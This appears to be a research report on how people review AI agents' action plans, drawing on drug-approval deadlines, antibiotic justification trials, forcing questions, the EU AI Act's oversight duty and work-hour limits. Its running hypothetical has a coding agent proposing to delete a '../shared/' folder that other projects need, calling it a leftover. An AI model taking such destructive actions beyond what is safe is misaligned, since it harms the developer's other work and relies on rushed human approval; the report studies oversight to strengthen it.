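Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is more precise, ranging from 6% to 32% more, while the American one ranges from no difference to about 50% more. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar excess of reports. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. The drug is only a suspected cause of the harm in each report. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, but the American result held up after adjusting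 for the size of each drug's market.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried approvals lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is the product of 77 December approvals a year, about 1,200 reports per drug, a 20% excess and the 7.6% share of reports that involve a death. It depends on the assumption that the excess reports describe harm that a slower review would have prevented, which nobody has shown. They also cite two analyses co-written by the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli that question the link between formal deadlines and safety.

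### Why a deadline favours approval

A regulator could meet the formal deadline just as well by rejecting the waiting applications. According to Cohen and colleagues, regulators favour approval because other people count approvals. The FDA publicises how many drugs it approves, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also protest immediately against rejections. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter described outside pressure that grows as a deadline approaches.

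Deadlines can bias decisions about AI plans in the same way, perhaps more strongly. Suppose the developer in the cleanup job is about to go home and the agent is waiting for an answer. If the developer approves the plan, the agent can work overnight. Rejecting it means reading a new plan, and leaving it until morning loses a night of work. The developer therefore has a reason to approve that is unrelated to whether the plan is safe. A colleague would also notice an unfinished task the next day, but might not notice the missing `../shared/` folder until spring.

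Too little time and a deadline can therefore cause different errors. A patent examiner with ten hours may never find the document that would justify a refusal, even if they are willing to refuse. A drug reviewer at a deadline may have noticed a problem and still approve, because refusing would mean more work just as the deadline arrives. More time for each plan would help someone in the examiner's position, but it might not help the developer leaving work, who needs a way to postpone the decision without losing a night of the AI's work.

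### What delay costs

Slow review also does harm, as patients' groups and drug companies stressed when they pressed for deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner would prevent almost 1,200 deaths. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues say that laxer review could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious, though there would be no reason to confine it to December.

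The law introduced fees as well as deadlines, so the faster reviews don't show what effect the deadlines had. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 study argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would be just as efficient and would avoid the extra safety risk. Its data can't prove this, because the fees and deadlines began together.

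The patent office faces the same pressure. According to USPTO, its backlog of unexamined applications grew from about 576,000 in 2020 to 838,000 in January 2025, and the wait for a first decision grew from 14.8 to 20.5 months. The office's director has said that shortening the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to the average company's value, a figure from USPTO studies. The office has nearly 9,000 examiners and funding for 1,500 more (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026).

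The newest American scheme sets much shorter deadlines than the 1992 law. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes vouchers, announced in June 2025, that promise a decision in one to two months on drugs that serve national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Review teams still make their own recommendations, but they discuss them with a panel of senior officials. When the FDA awarded the first vouchers, it said it can extend a review if its scientists think that is necessary, so the deadline is not fixed.

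The consumer group CSPI (2026) opposed the voucher scheme in its submission to the FDA's public hearing in June, partly because the short timeline could endanger patients. BioSpace's *FDA's New Voucher Program Hints at Broader Policy Agenda, Making Many Uncomfortable* reports calls to pause or cancel the scheme and concern about interference by senior officials. A deadline and a superior with a stake in the outcome would together push reviewers towards approval more strongly than either would alone.

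It is too early to judge the safety of the voucher drugs. The FDA lists nine approvals between December 2025 and July 2026. One was for a higher dose of semaglutide, a familiar drug, and the first for a drug with a new active ingredient came in April. The list leaves out rejections and extended reviews, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate. Nine drugs are also a small sample. Even if 15% of voucher drugs eventually had serious problems, as in the corrected 2008 data, there would be a 23% chance that none of these nine did.

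Delaying an AI plan usually does less harm than delaying a drug. Checking the cleanup command for thirty more seconds would delay the developer only that long, although the delay would matter more if a team were waiting or a live system were down. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before a year-end or holiday. Regulators would review these drugs again before they went on sale. An agent could easily do something similar. It could move `build/`, `tmp/` and `../shared/` to a holding folder that evening, carry on with the job, and ask the next morning for permission to delete them. By then, the developer's other projects might have failed because `../shared/` was missing, and the developer could restore it with one command.

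## Written reasons, accountability and forced checks

A holding folder gives the developer a second chance to think about `../shared/`, but it won't help someone who clicks yes again the next morning. Some organisations try to make reviewers think harder by holding them accountable to others for their decisions, often by requiring a written reason. Designers have also tried making people answer a question before they can approve.

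### When being answerable improves judgment

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999 and found that accountability could weaken or strengthen people's biases. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

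Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must know that they will have to explain how they decided, not just how things turned out, to an audience whose views they don't know. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" and said that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

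People who know what their audience wants to hear can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know the audience's views, they have to think of objections from several sides. People who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it.

*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead these experienced professionals to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would accept. A developer whose manager wants the cleanup finished by Friday likewise knows which answer the manager would like.

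Accountability for outcomes is also weak when harm is rare. A developer who approves 400 commands unread has a perfect record until one of them does damage, and will then probably explain why the approval seemed reasonable. A team could instead tell developers in advance that a colleague will pick a few of the week's approvals at random and ask how each one was checked. This would meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, provided the colleague isn't known to favour speed.

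### Answering for decisions made with a machine

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out. A commission error is following the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In the cleanup job, overlooking the missing backup would be an omission error, and approving the deletion of `../shared/` because the agent calls it a leftover would be a commission error.

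Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it again in an experiment published in 2000. People who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors.

Accountability worked less well on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios that gave them chances to make both errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they searched the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps an experimenter's instructions add little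 for people who are already responsible for their passengers' lives. A line in a permission prompt saying "you are responsible for this command" probably wouldn't do much.

### Doctors who had to write a reason

The best evidence on written reasons comes from research on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, although viruses cause most cases and antibiotics don't work against viruses. American researchers changed clinics' software so that doctors had to explain these prescriptions.

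If a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an illness, an alert summarised the guideline and provided a box for the doctor to type a reason, with no ready-made answers to choose from. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything. The software excluded patients with conditions such as heart failure, for whom the guidelines might not hold.

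Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, expected the alert to work because it reminds doctors of the professional standard and puts their reputation at stake by making their reasons visible. They also expected it to help because it adds work only when doctors prescribe, which makes not prescribing the easier choice.

The pilot study found no benefit from requiring written reasons. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice to written reasons, a list of alternative treatments, monthly emails comparing them with the lowest prescribers, some combination of these, or nothing. Over a year, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%. It fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians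 who had to write reasons and from 29.4% to 5.9% among the others, a drop of about four-fifths in both groups. The odds ratio for written reasons was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.42 to 2.29. That range is wide enough that written reasons could have more than halved the odds of an inappropriate prescription or more than doubled them.

Prescribing fell even among the four clinicians assigned no measure, from 7 of 57 visits to 5 of 136. All 28 clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, and those who worked side by side may have picked up each other's habits. With so few bad prescriptions left, any measure had little to improve.

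The larger trial, published by Meeker and colleagues in 2016, avoided some of these problems by assigning whole practices instead of individual doctors. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Massachusetts and California for 18 months. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices and from 23.2% to 5.2% where clinicians had to write reasons. The extra fall was about 7 percentage points (range roughly 3 to 9). Comparing clinicians with the lowest prescribers gave an extra fall of about 5 points. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important*, the paediatrician Jeffrey Gerber noted that the control group also knew their prescribing was being monitored, which may have hidden part of the effect.

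Written reasons don't always change decisions this clearly. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, describe a trial with 96 primary care physicians who received lists of patients eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. Some had to choose whether to prescribe a statin for each patient and justify the choice. Their prescribing rate for eligible patients was 4.1 percentage points higher than that of physicians working as usual, but the uncertainty range was −0.8 to 13.1, so the true effect could have been zero. Adding a comparison with their peers raised the gain to 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5).

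None of these trials shows whether doctors thought harder about each patient. Some may have skipped the antibiotic to avoid typing a reason or letting colleagues see a weak excuse. Their motive hardly matters for colds, since the researchers counted only prescriptions that the guidelines advised against. It would matter much more with a coding agent, because most of its requests should be approved.

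### What happened when the prompts stopped

The researchers checked prescribing again a year after the larger trial ended. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | End of the trial | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Controls | about 14% | about 12% |

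The end-of-trial rates are about a point higher than in the 2016 report, but the pattern is the same. The written-reasons group's lead over the controls shrank from about 8 points to about 2. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the group that had received peer comparisons still did significantly better than the controls.

In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that peer comparison had made careful prescribing part of doctors' professional self-image, while written reasons depended on the software. But the effect of peer comparison can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had combined teaching with this kind of feedback. Antibiotic prescribing for respiratory illnesses fell from 35.2% of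 visits to 23.0%, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the drop.

A coding agent's vendor can leave the prompts in place, so it isn't a serious objection that the effect fades once they stop. It matters more whether the effect lasts while people keep getting prompts. In the larger trial it held for 18 months, which is encouraging, but doctors seldom saw the alert. Clinicians in the pilot each prescribed an antibiotic at an average of about 27 of the relevant visits in a year, so an alert would have come up two or three times a month, while a developer can get that many prompts in a minute.

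### Reasons picked from a menu

Hospital software often lets doctors pick their reason for overriding an alert from a list. This takes less time and thought than typing one, and Alabama physicians admitted to picking meaningless reasons just to get past allergy alerts.

The kidney-disease alerts described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* had a menu of stock reasons for overriding them, and doctors who overrode an alert mostly picked one of these, such as "will review chart". They also typed 98 comments. Some were useful, including "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease), which indicated that the alert was about the wrong patient. Another was just "x", and in one a doctor complained in capital letters that the alert stopped them from starting the visit. Doctors could avoid giving a reason by clicking "remind me next visit", which they did for 182 of the 1,243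 alerts. In 18 of these cases, they put the alert off again at a later visit. The researchers suggest that some were too busy to act and that others may have used the button to avoid the question.

Four patients appear to have been prescribed a drug by mistake from within the alert. One of them noticed an unfamiliar medicine on a visit summary and wrote to the doctor. The alerts still helped overall, because doctors took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% where doctors didn't see the alerts. That result reflects the whole alert, including its ready-made orders, so the menu may have contributed nothing.

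Unlike this menu, the antibiotic trial offered no stock answers and publicly recorded when a box was left blank. Those features may explain why its written reasons worked, but the trial didn't compare typed reasons with a menu. A team that adds a reason field to permission prompts could still learn from the answers. If developers keep typing "it's only the build folder", an allow rule for that folder would help more than the field.

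### Questions that come before the decision

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists for this purpose, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. Their forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

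Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such questions help people judge AI plans. They recruited 214 people online for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft written from it. Three of the plans contained a fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's version of the check, then rated the work again and wrote comments on it.

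A control group of 60 people only clicked "Proceed". Another 45 picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A third group of 50 named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

The table lists the differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Cramér's V and *r* both range from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

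| What people did or said | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted faulty work | Less often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.19 |
| Judged the work correctly | More often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 |
| Changed their first rating | More often with assumptions than with no question | V = 0.12 |
| Changed their first rating | More often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 |
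| Found the question mentally demanding | Less with assumptions than with both questions | *r* = 0.12 |
| Found the question helpful | More with both questions than with assumptions | *r* = 0.17 |
| Found the question helpful | More with both questions than with what-if | *r* = 0.10 |

These effects are small. With two groups of nearly equal size, a V of 0.19 means a gap of at most 19 percentage points in how often people accepted faulty work. Overall task workload didn't differ reliably between the groups, so the assumptions question seems to have added little effort.

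Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It worked better than the what-if question, but the data don't show that it worked better than asking no question, because no version differed significantly from the "Proceed" button in how often people accepted faulty work. The statistical test also treated each person's three answers about faulty work as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

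A second analysis in the paper's appendix, which allows for differences between people and tasks, puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, the reverse of the main result. It also contradicts the main text by showing faulty work as easier to judge than sound work. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in this analysis, in which case it would support the main result. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is only weak evidence for the assumptions question.

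It is also unclear which question people preferred. Ghosh and colleagues say users found the what-if question more helpful, but its ratings weren't significantly higher than the assumptions question's. Asking both questions together got the highest ratings but did no better at stopping people from accepting faulty work. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question on its own, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. One interviewee was unsure where to start checking a draft until the assumptions question led them to a step that relied on information the AI didn't have. Another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

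Assumptions may be easier to examine because each step of a plan already contains some, whereas a what-if question requires the reader to imagine a different course of events and follow it through. In the cleanup job, a developer asked what step 1 assumes might answer "that nothing else uses these folders" and then check. Once the agent has named the folders, a what-if question, such as what happens if the agent is wrong about `shared/`, could work better. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that what-if questions may be more useful at later stages of programming work, for finding unusual cases and possible failures.

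The quality of the question also matters. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the assumptions that participants chose from. If the model that plans the cleanup has missed that another project might need `shared/`, it probably won't list that as an assumption to examine. The check would then have the same gap as the plan.

### What reasons and questions cost

If typing a reason takes 15 seconds, doing it at each of 100 prompts would take 25 minutes. If the program asked only before deletions outside the project, and there were four a day, it would take one minute. Asking rarely would also be less annoying and slow habituation.

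People can satisfy a requirement without doing any of the thinking it is meant to produce, like the doctor who typed "x" or a developer who writes "needed for cleanup" under every command. Ghosh and colleagues' participants usually examined more plan steps than the one they had to, which is a good sign. But they did five tasks in an hour and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would treat the fortieth question of the day.

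Having to write a reason could also make people refuse too many requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the extra work leads people to refuse another 7 in every 100 without getting better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. They would stop about 0.7 more harmful requests and 69 more acceptable ones. To check for this kind of error, researchers in the antibiotic pilot looked up patients who came back with a bacterial infection within 30 days, and a physician judged whether an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. A software team could similarly count refused commands that the user later had to run by hand.

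Claude Code's permission prompts make refusing more work than approving. For a deletion outside the project, it would make more sense to ask the user for a short reason for approving.

AI may make written reasons much less useful. The doctors in the pilot wrote theirs in 2012, when a computer couldn't easily do it for them. A developer today can copy the agent's own description, "Remove leftover build folders", or have a second model write something more convincing. The record would then contain a good reason that no person had thought about, and a colleague reading it later would have trouble noticing. Explaining a few decisions to a colleague in conversation would be harder to fake, though it would take up the colleague's time too.

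### The European Union's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

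Article 14 doesn't require written reasons or forced questions. Its awareness requirement is a weak safeguard by itself, since knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily lead people to check more. Much will depend on the technical standards that turn the duty into specific designs, and those weren't ready in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before the rules took effect.

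The rules had been due to apply from the summer of 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the delayed obligations. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applicants and judging creditworthiness, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

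An AI agent that ranks job candidates could therefore fall under Article 14 from December 2027. Software cleanup isn't on the Annex III list, so the developer in the cleanup job will normally get only the checks the vendor or employer chooses to provide.

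## Work-hour limits and fatigue in safety-critical review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk AI to know their own biases, but it doesn't limit how long they may work or how many decisions they may make in a day. U.S. airlines, nuclear plants, control towers and medical laboratories all have limits of that kind.

Work-hour limits address two kinds of decline. Bodily fatigue comes from too little sleep, too many hours awake, or working when the body would normally be asleep, and it impairs whatever the person does. The vigilance decrement is a drop in detection during a single spell of watching for something rare, and it can affect someone who slept well. Both differ from decision fatigue, the disputed idea that making decisions itself wears people down.

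### How much people lose

Sleep researchers often use a ten-minute test in which a person presses a button whenever a counter appears, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues tested 48 healthy adults who spent eight, six or four hours a night in bed for two weeks, or went three nights without sleep. By the end, people in the six-hour and four-hour groups lapsed about as often as people who had missed up to two whole nights. Their ratings of sleepiness rose only slightly, so a developer who has slept six hours a night for two weeks may still feel fit to review a plan.

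Dawson and Reid (1997) had forty volunteers repeatedly take a hand-eye coordination test while staying awake for 28 hours and, on another day, while drinking alcohol. After 17 hours awake, which is midnight for someone who gets up at seven, they did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as with 0.10%, which is over the legal driving limit in every American state. Because everyone got up in the morning, the long stretches awake ran into the night, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hours awake from that of time of day. The test also involved steering a cursor, which is a different skill from reading a command.

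Norman Mackworth (1948) made the classic measurement of the vigilance decrement to find out how long radar operators could keep a good watch. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, once a second, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour. The decline disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Signal detection theory helps to explain such losses, and McCarley and Yamani (2021) found three contributions to them: people became less ready to report a signal, became less able to tell signals from noise, and sometimes were not attending at all.

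Experts at work don't always show the same pattern. In English breast screening, two readers judge each batch of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader work through some batches in the opposite order, so that lapses late in a batch would affect different women for each reader. This made no difference. Among 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. In a later analysis of these data, readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, while the share of cancers they found didn't change reliably. The batches were short, typically about 35 women, and the readers were specialists who had chosen this work. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Mackworth's curve applies to every stream of judgments.

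### Rules that limit hours

| Work | Longest stretch | Rest | Limit over a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, passenger flights, basic crew | 9 to 14 hours on duty, with 8 or 9 of flying | 10 hours before duty | 100 flying hours in 28 days, 1,000 in 365 days |
| Nuclear plant staff | 16 hours in any 24 | 10 hours between shifts, and 34 hours in any 9 days | 72 hours in 7 days, and either set days off or an average of 54 hours a week |
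| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours in a row | 10 hours between shifts, 12 after a midnight shift | 24 hours off in every 7 days |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 14 Part 117* sets duty and rest rules for pilots on passenger flights but not cargo flights. A pilot's maximum duty day depends on when duty starts and the number of flights. A pilot who reports between seven in the morning and noon for one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours, while one who reports between midnight and four may be on duty for only nine. Seven or more flights reduce the 14-hour limit to 11.5 hours, so the rule partly limits workload. The rest period must give the pilot an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, and the pilot must declare in writing before each flight that they are fit to fly. *Cumulative limitations*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), prohibits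 airlines from scheduling pilots beyond its long-run limits and pilots from accepting such assignments.

The nuclear rules in eCFR's *Work hours* cover people such as control-room operators, maintenance workers and guards. A break counts as time off only if the worker has a reasonable chance and a suitable place to sleep. Because the weekly limit is an average, someone could work 72 hours a week for three weeks and 36 for the next three and still average 54. During the first 60 days of a reactor outage, when there is a lot of maintenance to do, plants may drop the average for most staff and lower their minimum number of days off. Each plant must review its work-hour controls every year, paying particular attention to anyone who received more than one waiver.

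These rules may soon loosen slightly. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June to stop requiring annual reports on fatigue management and to add an exception for events that trap staff on site. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a plant could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days during such an event without repeatedly applying for waivers.

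Rest rules for air traffic controllers have changed more often. *Maximum hours*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits tower controllers to ten consecutive hours of work. In April 2024, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered longer breaks between shifts after three sleep scientists reviewed controllers' schedules. The directive states that rest should take account of the time of day (FAA, 2024). The resulting rule, the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025), required ten hours off between shifts and twelve before and after a midnight shift.

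The FAA's requirement that air traffic controllers get twelve hours of rest before a midnight shift lasted less than a year. The agency's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended it from 1 January to 31 December 2026, leaving the general ten-hour minimum. Vasile, in *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*, reports that the agency wanted to make it easier to staff its centres and said controllers would still be rested.

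The two hours matter because of when they fall. A controller who finishes a morning shift at 1 p.m. can now start a night shift at 11 p.m. the same day. If they got up at 5 a.m. and couldn't sleep in the afternoon, they start it after 18 hours awake. According to Robards of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, the scientists had also urged the FAA to abolish the schedule that produces such turnarounds, in which controllers work two afternoons, two mornings and then a night.

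The FAA has been more willing to accept naps. According to its *Relief Periods* (2026), the agency and the controllers' union agreed to develop a policy that lets controllers sleep during recovery breaks if staffing allows. Supervisors must still prevent sleep in rooms where people are controlling aircraft.

### A limit on the number of judgments

Unlike these rules, the American rule for cervical smears limits how many decisions a person makes. A screener searches each slide under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among what may be tens of thousands. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on laboratories that paid people to rush through huge numbers of slides, and Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the next year. The resulting regulation allows a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours.

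*Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), from the screeners' professional society, ASCT, quotes the rule's statement that 100 slides is an "absolute maximum" and not a performance target. A supervisor must set each screener's limit based on that person's results and reassess it at least every six months.

Dividing the hours by the slides gives the average time per judgment:

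| Rule or study | Items | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| US limit | 100 in 8 hours | 4.8 minutes |
| New York's limit for cervical slides | 80 in 8 hours | 6 minutes |
| ASCT's 2012 suggestion | 70 in 7 hours | 6 minutes |
| US limit with AI-selected images | 200 in 8 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Yan's simulated day of agent actions | 18 in one sitting | about 8 seconds |

The federal limit allows 36 times as long per slide as Yan's participants took per action. A slide contains far more to look at than a sentence such as "Read your private messages", so a fair limit for approvals would be higher than the one for slides. Even at the 39 seconds per request that people took in Hossain and colleagues' experiment when they had the full log to read, a reviewer could judge about 740 requests in eight hours. Nobody has measured how many requests a person can judge before accuracy falls.

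The limit sets an average time per slide, not a minimum, so a screener could rush through 20 slides and spend longer on the rest. The current rules in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) are somewhat stricter. They count only hours spent examining slides, so a person who screens for four hours may examine 40 cervical slides. That total includes slides the person examined for other employers. Laboratories must also have a second person recheck 10% of the cervical slides that a screener called normal. In August, the state proposed raising its limit to the federal 100 while still counting only time spent examining slides.

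It is unclear how much the exact workload limit matters. An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, argues that heavier workloads lead to more missed abnormalities and that the maximums for machine-assisted screening are too high for most people. The best evidence to the contrary comes from the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, which covers an AI that picks out the cells most worth examining. Twelve screeners used it on 1,994 cases. Their median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones caught about as many abnormal slides as the slower ones.

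The slowest screener caught 98% of abnormal cases but wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones, while the fastest caught 92% and wrongly flagged 6%. The slowest may have been more suspicious rather than more careful. Comparing different screeners also can't show what happens when one person speeds up, because a skilled screener may be both fast and accurate. More than 30% of the cases at every site were abnormal, which makes abnormal cells easier to find than in ordinary screening.

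### A limit that already applies to people checking AI

The Genius system is also the clearest example of a work limit for people who review an AI's output. Its algorithm shows the screener a gallery of cells in five rows of six, with more available on request, and the screener must look at the whole gallery before reaching a diagnosis. The FDA counts each such review as half a slide, which lets one person do up to 200 a day. A case that also needs a full look through the microscope counts as one and a half slides.

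The AI therefore doubled the number of judgments a person may make. In the clinical study, screeners and pathologists called 8.3% of abnormal slides normal when they used it and 9.9% when they examined the glass by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. But the screeners in the timing study weren't working on that study full-time, so their results don't show whether accuracy holds up over 200 cases in a day. At the typical pace of about 100 seconds per case, 200 cases would take five and a half hours of continuous screening. Regulators had set the same limit for an earlier machine that pointed screeners to parts of the slide, and CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that a rival device received a limit of 170.

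Limits written specifically for people who monitor AI seem to be rare elsewhere, but general labour law still applies. The European Union's Working Time Directive, for example, gives most employees 11 hours of rest a day and caps the average week at 48 hours. These rules would protect a reviewer of AI decisions from some physical fatigue, but they would not limit the number of approvals per hour.

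### Trials of doctors' hours

Whether limits on hours reduce errors is a question that researchers have tested best on doctors in training, who in the United States often work shifts of 24 hours or more. The table sets long shifts against short ones in four large studies:

| Trial | Where | Outcome | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues (2004) | Two intensive care units at one Boston hospital | Serious errors by first-year doctors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
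| FIRST (2016) | 117 surgical training programmes | Patients who died or had a serious complication | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| iCOMPARE (2019) | 63 internal medicine programmes | Deaths within 30 days, year before → trial year | 12.6% → 12.5% | 12.7% → 12.2% |
| ROSTERS (2020) | Six children's intensive care units | Serious errors by resident doctors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

In the 2004 trial, researchers eliminated the long shifts and shortened the working week. Observers who followed the doctors recorded 36% more serious mistakes on the old schedule. A companion study by Lockley and colleagues looked for the cause and found that doctors on the new schedule worked about 65 hours a week instead of 85, slept almost an hour more a night, and had fewer than half as many attention failures while working at night. The observers could see which schedule the doctors were on, which may have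 influenced what they recorded, but the sleep measurements fit the result.

FIRST and iCOMPARE tested a narrower change. Both kept the 80-hour weekly limit for everyone but allowed some programmes to lengthen shifts and shorten the breaks between them. Patients did about equally well either way, but the two groups of doctors may have been about equally tired. In a part of iCOMPARE that tracked 398 first-year doctors, those on flexible rules slept 6.85 hours a day and those on standard rules 7.03, a difference of 11 minutes. Such a small difference can't show much about the effect of sleep. Death rates are also an imprecise measure of junior doctors' mistakes, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of them. iCOMPARE could rule out only an increase of about one death per 100 patients or more.

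In ROSTERS, shorter shifts seemed to increase serious errors. Doctors who worked no more than about 16 hours at a stretch made 53% more of them, after adjustment, than doctors who worked 24 hours or longer. But the results varied widely between hospitals, with errors rising at three, staying similar at two and falling at one.

The best explanation is workload. Some hospitals moved to shorter shifts without enough extra doctors, and each doctor looked after 8.8 patients on average instead of 6.7. Doctors who have to do the same work in fewer hours are rushed, even if they are well rested. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the difference in errors disappeared. This doesn't prove that workload was the cause, since hospitals with heavier workloads may have differed in other ways, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

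Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand patients over to each other more often, and details get lost in these handovers. In FIRST, 46% of the surgical trainees under the standard rules said they had handed over a patient with an active problem, compared with 32% under the flexible ones. When Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover format and training at nine children's hospitals, medical errors fell by 23%. They compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

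### What limits would change for people approving AI plans

A rule on working hours would help with the cleanup job if the developer reached the deletion prompt at one in the morning. A tired developer may not think of the other two projects that use `../shared/`, and Van Dongen and colleagues' evidence suggests they may not realise how tired they are. That is a good reason to set the stopping time by rule. Similarly, pilots must judge their own fitness to fly, but airlines don't rely on that judgment alone.

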